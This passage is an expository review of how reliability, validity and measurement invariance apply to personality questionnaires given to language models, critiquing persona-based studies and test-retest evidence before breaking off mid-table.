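# Reliability and Measurement Invariance as Tests of Trait Claims about Language Models

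## What reliability and validity mean for a trait score

Psychometrics is the measurement of attributes that can't be observed directly, such as personality, values and attitudes, usually with questionnaires. In recent years researchers have given these questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The published results often contain trait claims, such as that a model is agreeable, risk-averse, or more conscientious than the average person. A trait is a stable disposition that would explain a pattern of answers. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) name reliability and validity as two principles that any such measurement rests on. Reliability means that the results are consistent, and validity means that the score measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed exact definitions of both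 for human respondents, and some of those definitions work in unexpected ways when the respondent is a model.

### From answers to a score

The claim "this model is highly agreeable" refers to agreeableness, which covers warmth and concern for other people. It is one of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions into which psychologists commonly divide personality. A 50-item questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire items, includes ten short statements for this trait. The respondent rates how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate"). Six statements are forward-keyed, meaning that a high rating counts towards the trait, as with "Sympathize with others' feelings". The other four, such as "Insult people" and "Feel little concern for others", are reverse-keyed, so a high rating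 counts against it.

Before adding up the answers, the researcher has to recode those to the reverse-keyed items. The IPIP scoring rule turns a 1 on such an item into a 5 and a 2 into a 4, and leaves a 3 unchanged, which is the same as subtracting the answer from 6. Suppose the model answers 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 5 to the forward-keyed items and 1, 1, 2 and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones. The forward-keyed answers add up to 27, and the reverse-keyed answers become 5, 5, 4 and 4, which add up to 18. The total is 45, or an average of 4.5 per item. Without recoding, the average would have been 3.3, close to the midpoint of 3.

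The claim rests on a single score of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The word "highly" implies a comparison, either with the midpoint of the scale or with other respondents' scores. A respondent who answers 4 to every item, regardless of content, also scores slightly above the midpoint, at 3.2, which is one reason researchers try to separate the trait from response bias.

### True score, error and reliability

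If the researcher gave the same questionnaire again, the model might score 4.3 or 4.6, because chance usually plays a part in which word it generates next. Classical test theory, the standard account of such variation, splits every observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, a paper on the most widely used reliability coefficient, set the theory out in full. A respondent's true score is the average that this respondent would reach over many independent repetitions of the same test. The error is the difference between that average and the score on one occasion. Errors defined in this way average zero and do not correlate with the true scores. The variance of the scores across a group of respondents (the average squared distance from the group's mean) therefore splits as well, and reliability is the share of it that comes from true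 scores:

reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

The true score is a respondent's long-run average on one test under one set of conditions, and it need not correspond to any disposition. Only random variation counts as error, so if a model favours socially approved answers on every occasion, that tendency is part of its true score. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, applies this to biases that models pick up from their training text. Such biases push scores in a constant direction, so a score can be perfectly reproducible and still be invalid.

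The formula also makes reliability depend on the group being measured. Suppose the random error on the agreeableness score has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. In a sample of people whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, reliability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 0.90. In a set of chatbots that answer the same questionnaire with the same error, but whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.20. The measurement is no noisier, but the chatbots are so alike that the noise outweighs the differences between them.

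Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls the size of the error absolute reliability and the share of variance due to real differences between people relative reliability, and argues that researchers often confuse the two. Noise of 30 milliseconds in a reaction-time task is large if people differ by 5 milliseconds and small if they differ by 200. When respondents are alike, it is easy to show that their average differs from a fixed value, because the spread around the average is small. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows with simulated data that greater variance between respondents raises test-retest reliability but makes an effect of fixed size harder to detect. A study can therefore provide strong evidence that chatbots score above the midpoint on agreeableness even if its scores do not reliably distinguish one chatbot from another.

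### Three ways to estimate reliability

Nobody can observe true scores directly, so researchers estimate reliability from the agreement between measurements that should give the same result. In theory, these measurements are two parallel tests, meaning that each respondent has the same true score on both and the two sets of scores have the same variance. The correlation between two such tests equals the reliability. In practice, researchers approximate this in three ways.

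Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same respondents take the same test again. A language model should be retested using the same version and settings, since an update may change the respondent itself. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores on differently worded or formatted versions of a test that should be equivalent. Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one scale correlate with each other across respondents, so it needs only one administration.

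Each of the three checks treats something different as error, so a score can do well on one and badly on another. In the studies from 2024 and 2025 that Ye and colleagues reviewed, models often showed high internal consistency on multiple-choice personality tests but low parallel-forms reliability, because they were sensitive to the prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is rarely a problem with human respondents. IPIP tells its users that the order of the items and the number of response options do not matter very much, and lets them choose the format. That advice is based on experience with people, and we cannot assume it holds for models.

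Test-retest reliability can be misleadingly high. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, so its answers repeat almost perfectly. Lin notes that this may be the condition least like ordinary use, so the highest coefficient can describe a situation that users seldom meet. A correlation can also hide a change in scores. If every respondent scored half a point higher the second time, the correlation between the two occasions would be 1.0, although no score had repeated. A claim about the level of a trait ("highly agreeable") therefore needs agreement in the scores themselves as well as in their ranking.

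Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common benchmark for coefficients from established human instruments. The Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used personality questionnaire, reaches 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

### What Cronbach's alpha does and does not show

Cronbach's alpha is the usual summary of internal consistency. Its standardised form needs only the number of items, k, and the mean correlation between pairs of items, r:

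alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The formula compares the variance the items share with the total variance of their sum. For ten items with a mean correlation of 0.20, the numerator is 10 × 0.20 = 2 and the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.8, which gives an alpha of about 0.71. If the mean correlation is 0.61, alpha is 6.1 / 6.49, or about 0.94. Published human data fit the formula well. IPIP lists a ten-item scale for compassion, one aspect of agreeableness, with a mean correlation of 0.34 and an alpha of 0.84, which matches the formula. The full agreeableness scale in the same set has a mean correlation of only 0.22 but the same alpha, because it has twenty items and a longer scale can reach a given alpha with weaker correlations.

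A high alpha does not prove that a scale's items measure a single trait, though many readers take it as proof. Sijtsma and Pfadt explain that alpha depends on the average of the relations between items, while information about the number of traits is in the pattern of those relations, and very different patterns can have the same average. In an example by Cortina, retold in *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, the items belong to three independent dimensions and correlate at 0.30 within each. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen, although the scale still measures three unrelated things. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* describes internal consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a set of items to measure a single trait.

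Alpha can also underestimate reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the artificial example of a test that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three have almost nothing in common, so alpha is near zero, but each measurement would change little if repeated, so the reliability of the sum is close to 1. They argue that alpha is a lower bound to reliability and should be used only as that. The proof assumes that errors on different items are uncorrelated, and critics object that alpha can exceed reliability when errors are correlated. Sijtsma and Pfadt reject this objection because, they argue, correlated errors have no place in the theory from which the bound follows. The dispute matters in practice for language models because a model that answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation has its earlier answers in its context. Lin points out that the later answers then tend to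 fit the earlier ones simply because the model continues a text coherently.

Even when the items share a single thing, alpha doesn't show what it is. It could be agreeableness, a general readiness to give the approved answer, or near-identical wording. Lin warns that training a model to please human raters can make its answers more alike and inflate the correlations between items, making alpha artificially high.

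Studies that use models to imitate human survey respondents have found such overly tidy answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and the 68 questionnaire items those employees had answered. The models used a narrower part of the response scale than the employees did, with a standard deviation within one questionnaire of 0.79, against 1.19 for the employees. The models' answers were also more consistent with one another than human answers are, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė caution that this makes internal-consistency statistics look better than the human data would warrant. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) found something similar with questions about retirement saving. When they gave the model only demographic facts about each simulated person, its answers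 were consistent but differed little from person to person, and they did not reproduce how attitudes had combined to predict saving in an earlier human study. On this evidence, a very high alpha from a language model is a reason to look more closely at the answers.

### How unreliability limits validity

Random error weakens every correlation between a score and anything else. If two measures have reliabilities of R₁ and R₂, then

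observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the square root is an upper limit on the correlation a study can expect to observe. If an agreeableness score has a reliability of 0.40 and the criterion, such as a count of how often a model gives way in negotiations, has no measurement error, that limit is √0.40, or about 0.63. With a more realistic true correlation of 0.50, the expected correlation would be about 0.32. If the count of concessions also had a reliability of 0.50, it would fall to about 0.22.

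Psychologists often summarise this as the rule that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. The rule is slightly loose, since a score with a reliability of 0.40 can have a validity of up to 0.63, but lower reliability lowers the maximum validity. A weak correlation between a model's questionnaire score and its behaviour is therefore ambiguous. The trait may not govern the behaviour, or the score may be too noisy to tell whether it does. Readers cannot distinguish these explanations unless the study reports the score's reliability.

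Reliability does not guarantee validity. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stops at the top of its range and gives the same reading every time. The reading is very reliable but provides little information about the water's temperature.

### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the trait it is named after. Current psychometrics treats it as the overarching question, and the other kinds of validity supply parts of the answer. Lin stresses that this answer is an argument for one interpretation of a score in one kind of respondent, which evidence can strengthen or weaken. A questionnaire that is valid for people is therefore not automatically valid for language models.

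Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the whole trait and nothing else. A test of moral reasoning that consists only of trolley problems (dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several) leaves out most of morality. The items may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a familiar answer may reflect that data more than any disposition.

Convergent validity means that a score correlates with other measures of the same trait. The best evidence comes from a different method, such as human ratings of the model's conversations, because two questionnaires may correlate only because they use the same method. Discriminant validity means that a score does not correlate strongly with measures of different traits. If agreeableness and conscientiousness scores correlate almost perfectly, they probably measure the same thing.

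Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as behaviour. The Lithuanian data show how far it can diverge from internal consistency. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a statistical model to the simulated employees and tested it on real ones. The average R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, was −0.14, which is worse than guessing the mean for everybody. The same procedure trained on real employees reached 0.28.

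Comparing trait scores between groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the trait in the same way in every group or condition. Researchers test it at several levels of strictness. Without it, a score of 4.5 from a model and a score of 4.5 from a person may not represent the same level of the same trait.

### One respondent or a population

All these coefficients describe variation between respondents, so researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent. In human research, a respondent is clearly a person. For models, Ye and colleagues find two perspectives in the literature, and studies often don't explicitly choose between them. Some studies treat the model as a single individual and test whether its answers stay the same when the wording or the order of the options changes. Others treat it as a population, which they create by varying the prompts.

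A single individual has a true score, but the reliability ratio can't be computed without variance between respondents. A researcher can instead report the absolute error, meaning how far the score moves over repetitions or rewordings. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, objects to true scores that rest on imagined repetitions with one person, because only a single observation of that person is available. A model, however, can take the same questionnaire a thousand times in fresh conversations, with no memory of earlier ones, so the repetitions can actually be run.

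Those thousand runs, however, share one model, one prompt and one set of settings. They therefore have one true score, and any difference between them is error by definition, so they can't be treated as a thousand respondents. If a researcher computes alpha across such runs and finds it high, the most likely reason is that a chance answer to the first item influenced the later ones in the same conversation. Lin also notes that counting 1,000 outputs of one model as 1,000 independent participants makes the confidence intervals artificially narrow. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.01. That precision applies only to this model under this prompt, not to a reworded version or to language models in general.

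The population can also consist of personas. A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a described character, such as a retired teacher with strong religious views, and each character counts as a respondent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) takes this approach. It measures reliability as the correlation between two independent answers by the same simulated person, divided by the corresponding correlation for real people who answered twice. The differences between respondents come largely from the descriptions that the researcher wrote. High reliability therefore shows that the model distinguishes the characters consistently, which is useful for simulating surveys, but not that the model has its own level of agreeableness without a persona, because that condition was never among the respondents.

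Testing the claim that one model is more agreeable than another requires a sample of models, which is smaller and more expensive than a sample of runs or personas. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to fix the unit of analysis before collecting data. This choice also determines whether invariance matters. Lin considers it irrelevant to describing a single model, potentially necessary for comparing several models, versions or sets of prompts, and required before interpreting a difference between model and human scores.

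## The study that reported valid personality scores in models

By 2023 several groups had given personality questionnaires to language models, but few had formally checked whether the scores were reliable or valid. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, ran those checks on 18 models and concluded that some models' scores passed. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. The figures below come from the revised preprint. The newest model tested was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results describe an earlier generation of systems.

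### The argument for using human questionnaires

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the programme. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which contains traces of the writers' personalities, values and beliefs. Pellert and colleagues argue that a model inevitably picks these up in training, and that they may influence its output, for instance when a company uses it to screen job applicants. Most questionnaires for such traits consist of statements and verbal answer options, so researchers can give them to a model with little change.

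Pellert and colleagues demonstrated the idea on openly available models from the BERT family, a generation older than today's chatbots. For each item, the model estimated how strongly the statement implied each answer option, and they combined these probabilities into scale scores. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), the six English-language models had similar profiles, with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). One multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. They note that the gap could come from the translation of the items or from differences in the training text. They called the traits metaphorical and left reliability and validity as open problems.

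Serapio-García and colleagues add an argument from the history of personality research. According to the lexical hypothesis, the personality differences that matter to a society end up in its vocabulary, mostly as single words. The Big Five came partly out of studies of how people use such words to rate themselves and others. A model trained on the same language should have learned that "talkative" goes with "energetic" and "unkind" with "selfish", and personality questionnaires rely on these connections. This makes it plausible that a model's answers will form human-like patterns. It doesn't establish whether the model has a stable level of any trait, because a model can learn how traits go together without having them.

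### How one model became 1,250 respondents

The main instrument was the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item questionnaire with 60 items for each of the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The BFI was a second measure of the same traits. Eleven other scales covered characteristics related to personality in people, such as aggression, mood, values and creativity. Together the instruments had 419 items.

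A single model provides no variation between respondents, so the researchers created respondents by varying the prompt. Each prompt told the model to "respond in a way that matches this description" and then described a person in a few short sentences. One of these people loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The researchers combined 50 descriptions with five lead-in phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", and five wordings of the answer scale, which produced 1,250 response profiles. The model answered all 419 items under each profile, so the researchers could pair a profile's score on one questionnaire with its score on another, as they would for a person who had taken both.

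Each item went into a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers took the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it generate text freely. This removed chance from the answers, so the study has no meaningful test-retest evidence. They acknowledge that free generation might give a more realistic picture of a model's behaviour.

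The study required at least 0.70 on three reliability coefficients: Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda-6 and McDonald's omega. Lambda-6 depends on how well the other items predict each item, and omega uses factor analysis to estimate how far the items reflect a single factor. The threshold for alpha is lenient for such long scales. With 60 items, standardised alpha reaches 0.70 when the mean correlation between items is about 0.04.

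Convergent validity required an average correlation of at least 0.60 between the IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait. For discriminant validity, these correlations had to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Criterion validity required the IPIP-NEO scores to relate to the 11 additional scales in the same direction as in human studies, and at least as strongly. A trait counted as valid in a model only if the scores passed all of these tests.

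### Personas as the source of variation

The main objection to the study is that all 1,250 respondents were the same model, and every difference between their scores came from the prompt. A high alpha means that a character who agrees with one extraversion item tends to agree with the others. A high convergent correlation means that a character who seems extraverted on one questionnaire also seems extraverted on the other. A model that is good at playing characters would produce both results, whether or not it had any level of extraversion of its own. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* argues more broadly that models show context-dependent statistical regularities in their output, rather than stable internal dispositions.

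Serapio-García and colleagues answer that controlled variation was "empirically necessary". Researchers cannot compute a correlation from one score per model, and in the team's view random resampling does not solve the problem. Reproducible personas produce a spread of scores that can be compared with other measures. The different wordings also let the team check whether the scores stayed reliable and valid when the instructions around an item changed.

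Later data show how little variation there is otherwise. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave the BFI to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 20 times each. Their mean agreeableness scores were 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27. The standard deviation between runs of the same model was between 0.13 and 0.32, compared with 0.72 between people.

The authors explain why the coefficients need personas, but not why they should apply to a model that answers without one. In the study's favour, most of the persona descriptions list hobbies, jobs and relatives without mentioning traits, although a few are more direct ("I'm usually very shy"). The models had to infer how outgoing or careful a truck driver with a garden would be, and the better ones did so consistently across two questionnaires. These inferences are a real and measurable property of a model, but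 they concern how it portrays other people, so a claim that the model itself is agreeable needs different evidence.

The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of profiles, because 25 profiles share each description. The authors considered the variation not random enough for conventional factor analysis, and an exploratory attempt recovered the expected five factors only in part. But the strongest correlations do not depend on counting every profile. If only the 50 descriptions count as respondents, a correlation of 0.90 still has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.94.

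### Results by model

Twelve of the 18 models had received instruction tuning, additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Their results on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI were as follows.

| Model | Lowest alpha for any trait (IPIP-NEO) | Mean correlation, same trait | Mean correlation, different traits | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
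| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
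| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The number before B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Eleven of the twelve models met the reliability threshold for alpha on every trait, and ten passed the convergent test. On the discriminant test, seven models reach the required difference of 0.40 in the table, but a summary table in the same preprint gives 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini, which would leave five.

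All six base models, which had no instruction tuning, failed. Llama 2 70B had a convergent correlation of 0.00, compared with 0.80 for its instruction-tuned counterpart. PaLM 62B's results show why relying on one coefficient is risky. Its omega was close to 1.00 and its lambda-6 was at least 0.92 for every trait, which would normally count as excellent. But its alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, and its scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at only 0.05.

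Convergent correlations rose with model size only in the instruction-tuned models. Among the Flan-PaLM models, the correlation rose from 0.69 at 8 billion parameters to 0.90 at 540 billion. The smallest model's results also varied by trait, with a correlation above 0.80 for neuroticism and below 0.40 for openness. Correlations for the base Llama 2 models stayed near zero at every size.

This pattern fits the persona objection well. A model's answers can differ between characters in an orderly way only if it follows the instruction to match a description, and base models are poor at following instructions. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly hypothesise that the mechanisms behind instruction-following and language understanding also help models to emulate personality traits.

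Two findings limit what the good coefficients can support. In people, the Big Five are only weakly correlated with one another, but in GPT-4o's answers the average correlation between different traits was 0.42. Part of that overlap could reflect a general tendency to give more or less approved answers, which would also inflate alpha. The two questionnaires also gave different results on whether larger models were more agreeable, even though their scores correlate strongly across personas. As Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 62 and then 540 billion parameters, its median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 to 3.67 and then 3.89, but the IPIP-NEO showed no noticeable rise.

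On the criterion tests, larger instruction-tuned models again did best overall, though size mattered less consistently. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security, three values that go with conscientiousness in people. Openness correlated with creativity at between 0.59 and 0.84 in the larger instruction-tuned PaLM and Llama 2 models. These criteria were also questionnaires, which the same model answered under the same personas. The researchers recognised that the shared method could have produced the agreement between questionnaires, so they used generated text as a separate check.

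### Shaping traits and checking them in generated text

For this part of the study, the researchers wrote trait levels into the personas. They started from a published list of adjective pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative", and expanded it to 104 adjectives covering the Big Five. They then used qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to turn each pair into a nine-level scale. For example, a persona at level 4 of extraversion was "a bit introverted" and "a bit silent", and one at level 9 was "extremely extraverted". Five traits at nine levels, combined with the 50 descriptions, gave 2,250 prompts.

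The IPIP-NEO scores followed the instructions closely. The average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80 in all 12 models except Llama 2-Chat 7B. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, almost the full width of the five-point scale, whereas Mistral 7B Instruct's rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. The median agreeableness of Llama 2-Chat 70B spanned 3.04 points when the prompt targeted agreeableness alone, but only 1.20 points when it also set the other four traits to extreme levels. Control remained strongest in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, with average spans of about 2.5 points.

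Four of the larger models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) then wrote social media status updates in character, using the same 2,250 descriptions. The researchers rated the personality expressed in the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a tool trained on real people's status updates. The ratings correlated with the models' IPIP-NEO scores at 0.67 on average. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.38 between people's questionnaire scores and the personality expressed in their language.

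This is the study's best evidence that the scores relate to something outside questionnaires, and the rating method does not depend on the model's own judgement. However, the comparison with people favours the models, because the prompts spread the characters evenly from extremely low to extremely high on each trait, and a wider spread produces higher correlations. The prompts for the questionnaire and the writing task also used the same adjectives, and the writing task explicitly asked for updates that reflected the character. The correlation of 0.67 therefore shows that one instruction moves questionnaire answers and writing in the same direction, but not whether an unshaped model's score would predict how it writes.

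### What the authors claim

Serapio-García and colleagues' central claim is that the personality scores of some models are reliable and valid when the prompts are set up in particular ways. They add that the evidence is stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models, and that prompts can shape the personality in a model's output. They call this personality "synthetic" throughout and describe it as something people may perceive in what a model writes. Ye and colleagues similarly define psychological constructs in models as systematic patterns of response that imply nothing about an underlying mental state.

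The authors do not claim that models have personalities in the human sense, that the questionnaires work for every model, or that the results extend beyond English. They also did not validate a score for any model's default personality. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an announcement of the journal article from St John's College, Cambridge, quotes Serapio-García as calling the idea that models have a personality "a loaded question". He also warns against "blindly trusting survey instruments" that psychologists developed for people, and points out that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively under the same prompts.

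Elsewhere, the preprint claims more broadly that test responses capture "latent LLM personality levels", and it proposes the method as an audit tool for predicting toxic behaviour before a model's release. That use would require scores for models as developers deploy them, which the persona experiments do not provide. Later papers can also omit the qualifications. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, says recent work has shown that language models exhibit "consistent and measurable synthetic personality traits". It does not limit the claim there to some models or prompts.

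### Later evidence that the tests transfer

More recent work supports the use of human inventories, mostly for simulated people. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* compared two measures of the same simulated agents, one derived from personality words and the other from a 100-item questionnaire for the HEXACO model, which has six traits instead of five. The correlations between the two measures had absolute values of 0.81 to 0.93 for honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, 0.69 for emotionality, and only 0.45 for openness.

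Better personas seem to improve the results. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) used personas built from interviews designed to bring out personality. It reports that the differences among simulated respondents were more like those among real people, and that their scores predicted personality-related behaviour. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, GPT-4o simulated a Spanish sample on a short version of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. Average neuroticism was fairly close to that of real samples, but extraversion was lower than in one of the human studies used for comparison.

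Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, came closest to testing the role-playing explanation directly. They gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and had the models answer nine other psychological scales as those people would. They report that the models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between scales with remarkable accuracy. This result is encouraging for simulating respondents, but it also means that human-like correlations between questionnaires, which made up much of the evidence for validity in the 2023 study, can arise when a model is predicting how someone else would answer.

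Even for simulation, the evidence is mixed. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT-generated answers to a brief Big Five questionnaire with those of 111 Italian university students. They argue that simulated data must have plausible average scores and also reproduce the variability of human answers and the relations between traits. They describe their results as cautionary.

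## Repeating, rewording and reformatting the same questionnaire

Serapio-García and colleagues' coefficients do not show whether a model without a persona would get the same score if it took the test again or took a slightly different version. The direct check is to give the model the questionnaire again, first unchanged and then reworded or reformatted. Two early research groups did this with models that are now several generations old, and they reached opposite conclusions.

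### Two early studies

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 2,500 versions of the BFI, made by combining five instruction templates, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label (such as "a, b" or "1, 2") and two orders of the answer scale. The model answered 17 to 27 items at a time, in random order, at temperature 0. They also gave the same versions to GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B.

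Huang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score under each setting with its average under the alternatives, for example English against the other nine languages. Only 7 of the 135 differences exceeded 0.15 points. The largest was between two of the five item wordings, which produced extraversion scores about 0.44 points apart. The standard deviation of the model's scores was about 0.4 on each trait, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 across people. The researchers judged this reliability satisfactory and drew the same conclusion about GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.0-Pro.

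By the same standard, the verdict on GPT-4-Turbo is hard to justify. Its standard deviations ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 and were larger than the human ones on three of the five traits. Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers describe as less consistent, had smaller standard deviations than GPT-4-Turbo on four traits.

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) used fewer versions and a stricter test. They took three prompts from earlier studies. One listed the answer options with letters, another listed them with numbers, and the third only asked for a number from 1 to 5. They then reversed the direction of the scale in each. ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models answered 300 IPIP items, 60 per trait, one at a time and at a temperature of 0.01.

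ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 with lettered options, 3.22 with numbered options and 2.47 with the plain scale. For each trait, Gupta and colleagues compared the 60 item scores under one prompt with the 60 under another, using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether two sets of values could come from the same distribution. Of the 30 comparisons for each model, the difference was significant in 29 for ChatGPT, 26 for Llama 2 13B, 24 for Llama 2 7B and 19 for Llama 2 70B. The researchers recommended against using such questionnaires to measure personality in language models.

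Their evidence on option order is weaker than these counts suggest. Half of the 30 comparisons are meant to test option order, but they compare the three reversed prompts with one another rather than with their original versions. The scoring is also unclear. On the plain scale, ChatGPT's scores in the two directions add up to roughly 6 on every trait, for example 2.47 and 3.60 for extraversion. This would happen if the model gave much the same numbers whichever end meant agreement, but also if it understood the scale both times and the researchers did not convert the reversed answers. The paper does not describe such a conversion.

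### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the different standards the two groups used to judge differences in scores. Gupta and colleagues used significance tests, which check for any difference at all, while Huang and colleagues checked whether the differences were small relative to those between people. Each group would probably have reached the opposite conclusion using the other's standard. Well over half of the 135 differences in Huang and colleagues' data are statistically significant, because with 2,500 data points even a shift of 0.05 points can be significant. ChatGPT's average scores under Gupta and colleagues' six prompts have standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.71, depending on the trait. Each is below the human value that Huang and colleagues used for that trait, although the questionnaires differ.

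The human spread is a lenient standard, because a respondent who picked every answer at random would also meet it. The average of nine random answers on a five-point scale has a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.7 across people on the BFI's nine-item agreeableness scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average agreeableness of 4.13 does distinguish it from a random respondent, whose answers would average 3.

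How much variation is tolerable depends on the trait claim. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average agreeableness is about three of its own standard deviations above the midpoint, so the claim that it scores above the midpoint holds under most changes of format. A claim that one model is more agreeable than another is less secure, because the four models' averages ran only from 4.07 to 4.30 and each model's own spread was larger than that range. If a researcher tested each model on its own randomly chosen version of the questionnaire, the reliability of the differences between models would be about 0.03. Giving every model the same version would help to the extent that the format shifts all their scores equally.

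Another difference is that Huang and colleagues presented about half the questionnaire at once, while Gupta and colleagues presented each item alone. In *CAPE*, a study of how conversation history affects personality tests, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 120 items with the answer options in three orders. The model gave the same answer in all three orders for 12% of the items when each was presented alone, and for 59% when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. Part of the stability that Huang and colleagues found may therefore come from the model fitting its answers to one another.

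Another explanation Huang and colleagues offer is that they averaged several responses, while Gupta and colleagues took the most likely one. At temperatures this close to 0, repeated responses hardly differ, so this difference in method can explain very little.

### The same questionnaire five days later

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, measured test-retest agreement at the models' predefined settings. They tested GPT-3 twice in December 2022 and, for a later revision of the paper, six more models twice in June 2024. Each model's two tests were five days apart, with no model updates in between. The prompt told the models to pretend to be human.

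The researchers compared a model's answers to the items of a scale on the two occasions. One of their coefficients, weighted Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for answers that are close but not identical. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives the median kappa across the scales of three questionnaires, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The BFI-2 is the Big Five Inventory-2, the HEXACO-100 measures six traits, and the Short Dark Triad covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

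| Model | BFI-2 | HEXACO-100 | Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.73 (0.35 to 0.93) | 0.29 (−0.08 to 0.90) | 0.37 (0.33 to 0.83) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 (0.79 to 1.00) | 0.59 (0.38 to 0.92) | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.45) |
| GPT-4 | −0.17 (−0.23 to 0.49) | 0.02 (−0.19 to 0.60) | 0.80 (0.36 to 0.90) |
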